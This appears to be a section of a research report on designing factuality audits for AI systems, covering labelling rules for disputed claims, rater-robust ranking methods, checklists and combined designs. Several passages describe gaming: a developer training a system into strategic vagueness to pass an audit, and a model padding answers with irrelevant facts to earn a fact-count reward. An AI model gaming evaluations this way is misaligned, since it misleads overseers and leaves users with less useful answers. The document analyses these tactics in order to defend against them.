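Under the same instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of Mistral's answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54%. GPT-5.4 evidently treated correct extra details as errors, and Claude mostly did not. The order of the three models is the same in every column, so a labelling rule can make the rates useless without changing the ranking.

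Doubtful items can also raise a system's rank. In the work of Seo and colleagues, the small fact-checking model dropped from second place to fifth. It had scored 30.9 out of 100 on the ambiguous examples, compared with 9.4 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Part of the small model's original lead came from matching the datasets' labels on examples that had no clear answer.

### Whether rankings survive a change of raters

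The choice of raters, as well as the labelling rule, can affect a ranking. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring method designed to make rankings less sensitive to that choice. Its statistical model assumes that each answer has a true quality level (wrong, partly correct or correct) that nobody observes directly. The model estimates how often each rater gives each label to answers at each level, so it can adjust for an unusually strict rater. It then calculates the probability that an answer is at each level and uses those probabilities to give partial credit. If a correct answer scores 1 and a partly correct one scores 0.5, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and a 20% chance of being partly correct gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

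Bonagiri and colleagues tested the STABLEVAL method on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between the answers of six older AI models. It had 65 raters and about seven ratings per answer, and the raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of answers. When the researchers repeatedly removed some of the raters and recalculated the ranking, a model's rank had a standard deviation of 0.259 places under majority vote and 0.197 under STABLEVAL. With all the raters included, the two methods ranked the six models identically.

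Counting ties as wins moved GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of GPT-4, though the two were statistically indistinguishable. The other four models kept their places under every treatment of ties.

On two other datasets, one about abusive language and one about whether summaries were factually supported, all the methods gave perfectly stable rankings, but this was an easy test because each dataset compared only two systems. A set of medical summaries, with two raters and four to eight summaries per system, was too small for STABLEVAL to estimate how each rater behaves. Its rankings there were less stable than those from majority vote (0.587 places against 0.503), and the two methods ranked five of the six systems differently.

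STABLEVAL's gain on MT-Bench is modest. The method is better suited to rater error than to irreducible disagreement because it assumes that every answer has one true level. Stability is a weak test of a labelling rule. A rule that labelled every claim true would produce a perfectly stable tie. If doubt counted as true, System B would beat System A however many raters the auditor removed.

The effect of a labelling rule also depends on the number of systems compared. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowd workers on a dataset of preferences between six AI models. Two experts and two crowd workers rated each item. On the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet both groups ranked the six models identically.

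Jha shows that this was partly luck. Switching groups shifted the models' win rates by about two percentage points, enough to reorder models that are close together. Jha estimates that if models are evenly spaced over the same range, the chance that at least one changes place is 28% with six models, 86% with ten and almost 100% with twenty. A ranking of three or four models may therefore look robust only because the models are far apart.

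Changing the rule for ties could affect the ranking more than changing the raters. The two experts disagreed on about half of all items, so a tie-breaking rule had to decide those. Jha tried five rules. Four left the ranking unchanged, but one moved four of the six models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, in which raters preferred the answer in one position far more often than the answer in the other. An auditor can detect such effects by trying several rules before publishing a ranking.

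### Vague answers as a strategy

Suppose System A's developer trains it to replace specific statements with vague ones when it is unsure, so that "premiums rose by 22%" becomes "premiums rose substantially". If 20 of its false claims and 120 of its true ones become disputed as a result, System A becomes System B. Under a rule that counts disputed claims as true, the falsehood rate falls from 4% to 2%, even though users now get vague versions of 120 statements that were clear and accurate.

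A specific claim with probability *q* of being false adds *q* to the expected count of false claims, and a disputed claim adds its weight, *w*. Making a claim vague enough to be labelled disputed therefore lowers the expected rate of false claims whenever *q* is greater than *w*. If disputed claims count as true (*w* = 0), vagueness lowers the rate for any claim that could be false. If they count as false (*w* = 1), vagueness never lowers it, but the auditor reports claims as false that nobody has shown to be false. With a weight of 0.3, vagueness lowers the rate only for claims with more than a 30% chance of being false, where some caution is reasonable anyway.

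Developers can already train models to give vaguer answers. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) presents a way to make a model express uncertainty by answering less precisely. On two sets of factual questions, less specific answers were more often correct, and the researchers were able to train a model to adjust how specific it was to match its confidence. This can be honest, since someone who knows only the decade of an event shouldn't name a year. But a developer who wanted to pass an audit could use the same training to make a system vaguer than its knowledge requires.

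Publishing the share of unresolved claims makes the strategy visible. Readers would see that B has 2% false and 20% disputed claims, while A has 4% and 6%. But B would still pass a test that counts only false claims. A limit of, say, 10% on disputed claims would fail B and pass A. A's developer could still turn another 40 claims into disputed ones before reaching the limit. If one in seven of these had been false, as in the change from A to B, A's falsehood rate would fall from 4.0% to 3.4%.

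A limit on disputed claims could also penalise a system for answering questions on which experts disagree. The system can avoid the penalty by reporting the disagreement instead of taking a side. All systems in a comparison should answer the same questions, so that none can lower its share of disputed claims by avoiding difficult subjects.

Neither measure catches a clear, true and undisputed answer that tells the user very little, such as "Premiums changed." To discourage such answers, an auditor has to score how informative they are, and just counting correct facts is a poor way to do that.

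Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, show why. They trained a small language model with different rewards and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. An automated checker counted the facts that web sources supported, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the original model's:

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported facts per answer | Preferred to original |
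|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and number of facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on number | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on number | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding a model for the number of facts in its answers made them more accurate and detailed, but GPT-4o judged them worse because the model added correct statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance largely fixed this, but the problem returned when the number of facts was weighted heavily. No people checked these results, so they depend on the automated checker and on GPT-4o's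 preferences.

A checklist written before the audit is harder to exploit. For each question, the auditor lists the points that a good answer should include and records how many the system states clearly and correctly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports that models trained only to cover such a list still learn to exploit it. It proposes requiring every part of an answer to be both necessary and correct. An auditor could also report how much of each answer was unnecessary.

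### Combining the rules

An auditor can combine these measures. The table applies four designs to Systems A and B, with a limit of 5% on false claims:

| Design | Published for A | Published for B | Who passes | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt counts as true | 4.0% | 2.0% | Both | None |
| The same, with an interval | 4.0% to 10.0% | 2.0% to 22.0% | Both, if the limit applies to the lower figure | A label for disputed claims |
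| The same, with a 10% limit on disputed claims | 4.0% false, 6.0% disputed | 2.0% false, 20.0% disputed | A | Spot checks of that label |
| The same, with a checklist | Also the share of points covered | Also the share of points covered | A, if it covers enough points | A list for every question |

The default rule alone takes little work and is easy to understand, but it is also the easiest to game. Adding the interval takes little extra work and shows readers how much the result depends on the rule. The auditor must say in advance which end of the interval the limit applies to, or a developer will quote the lower figure and a critic the upper one. Separate limits for false and disputed claims stop a developer from hiding many vague claims behind a low falsehood rate. The checklist protects best against empty answers, but writing it takes expertise, so an auditor with a small budget could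 use it for a random part of the sample.

The interval's accuracy depends on how well the auditor finds disputed claims. If the auditor relies on split votes among three raters, they will miss the 37% of disputed claims on which all three agree by chance. System A's interval would then run from about 4.2% to 7.9%, which is too narrow. Letting raters mark a claim as open to both verdicts would help. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings without it. But raters often fail to notice a second reading, and one rater's verdict can't show whether others would disagree. For most audits, a reasonable compromise is to have three raters check every claim, with the extra label available, and to send specialists only the claims that the raters disagree on or that any of them marks as open to both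 verdicts.
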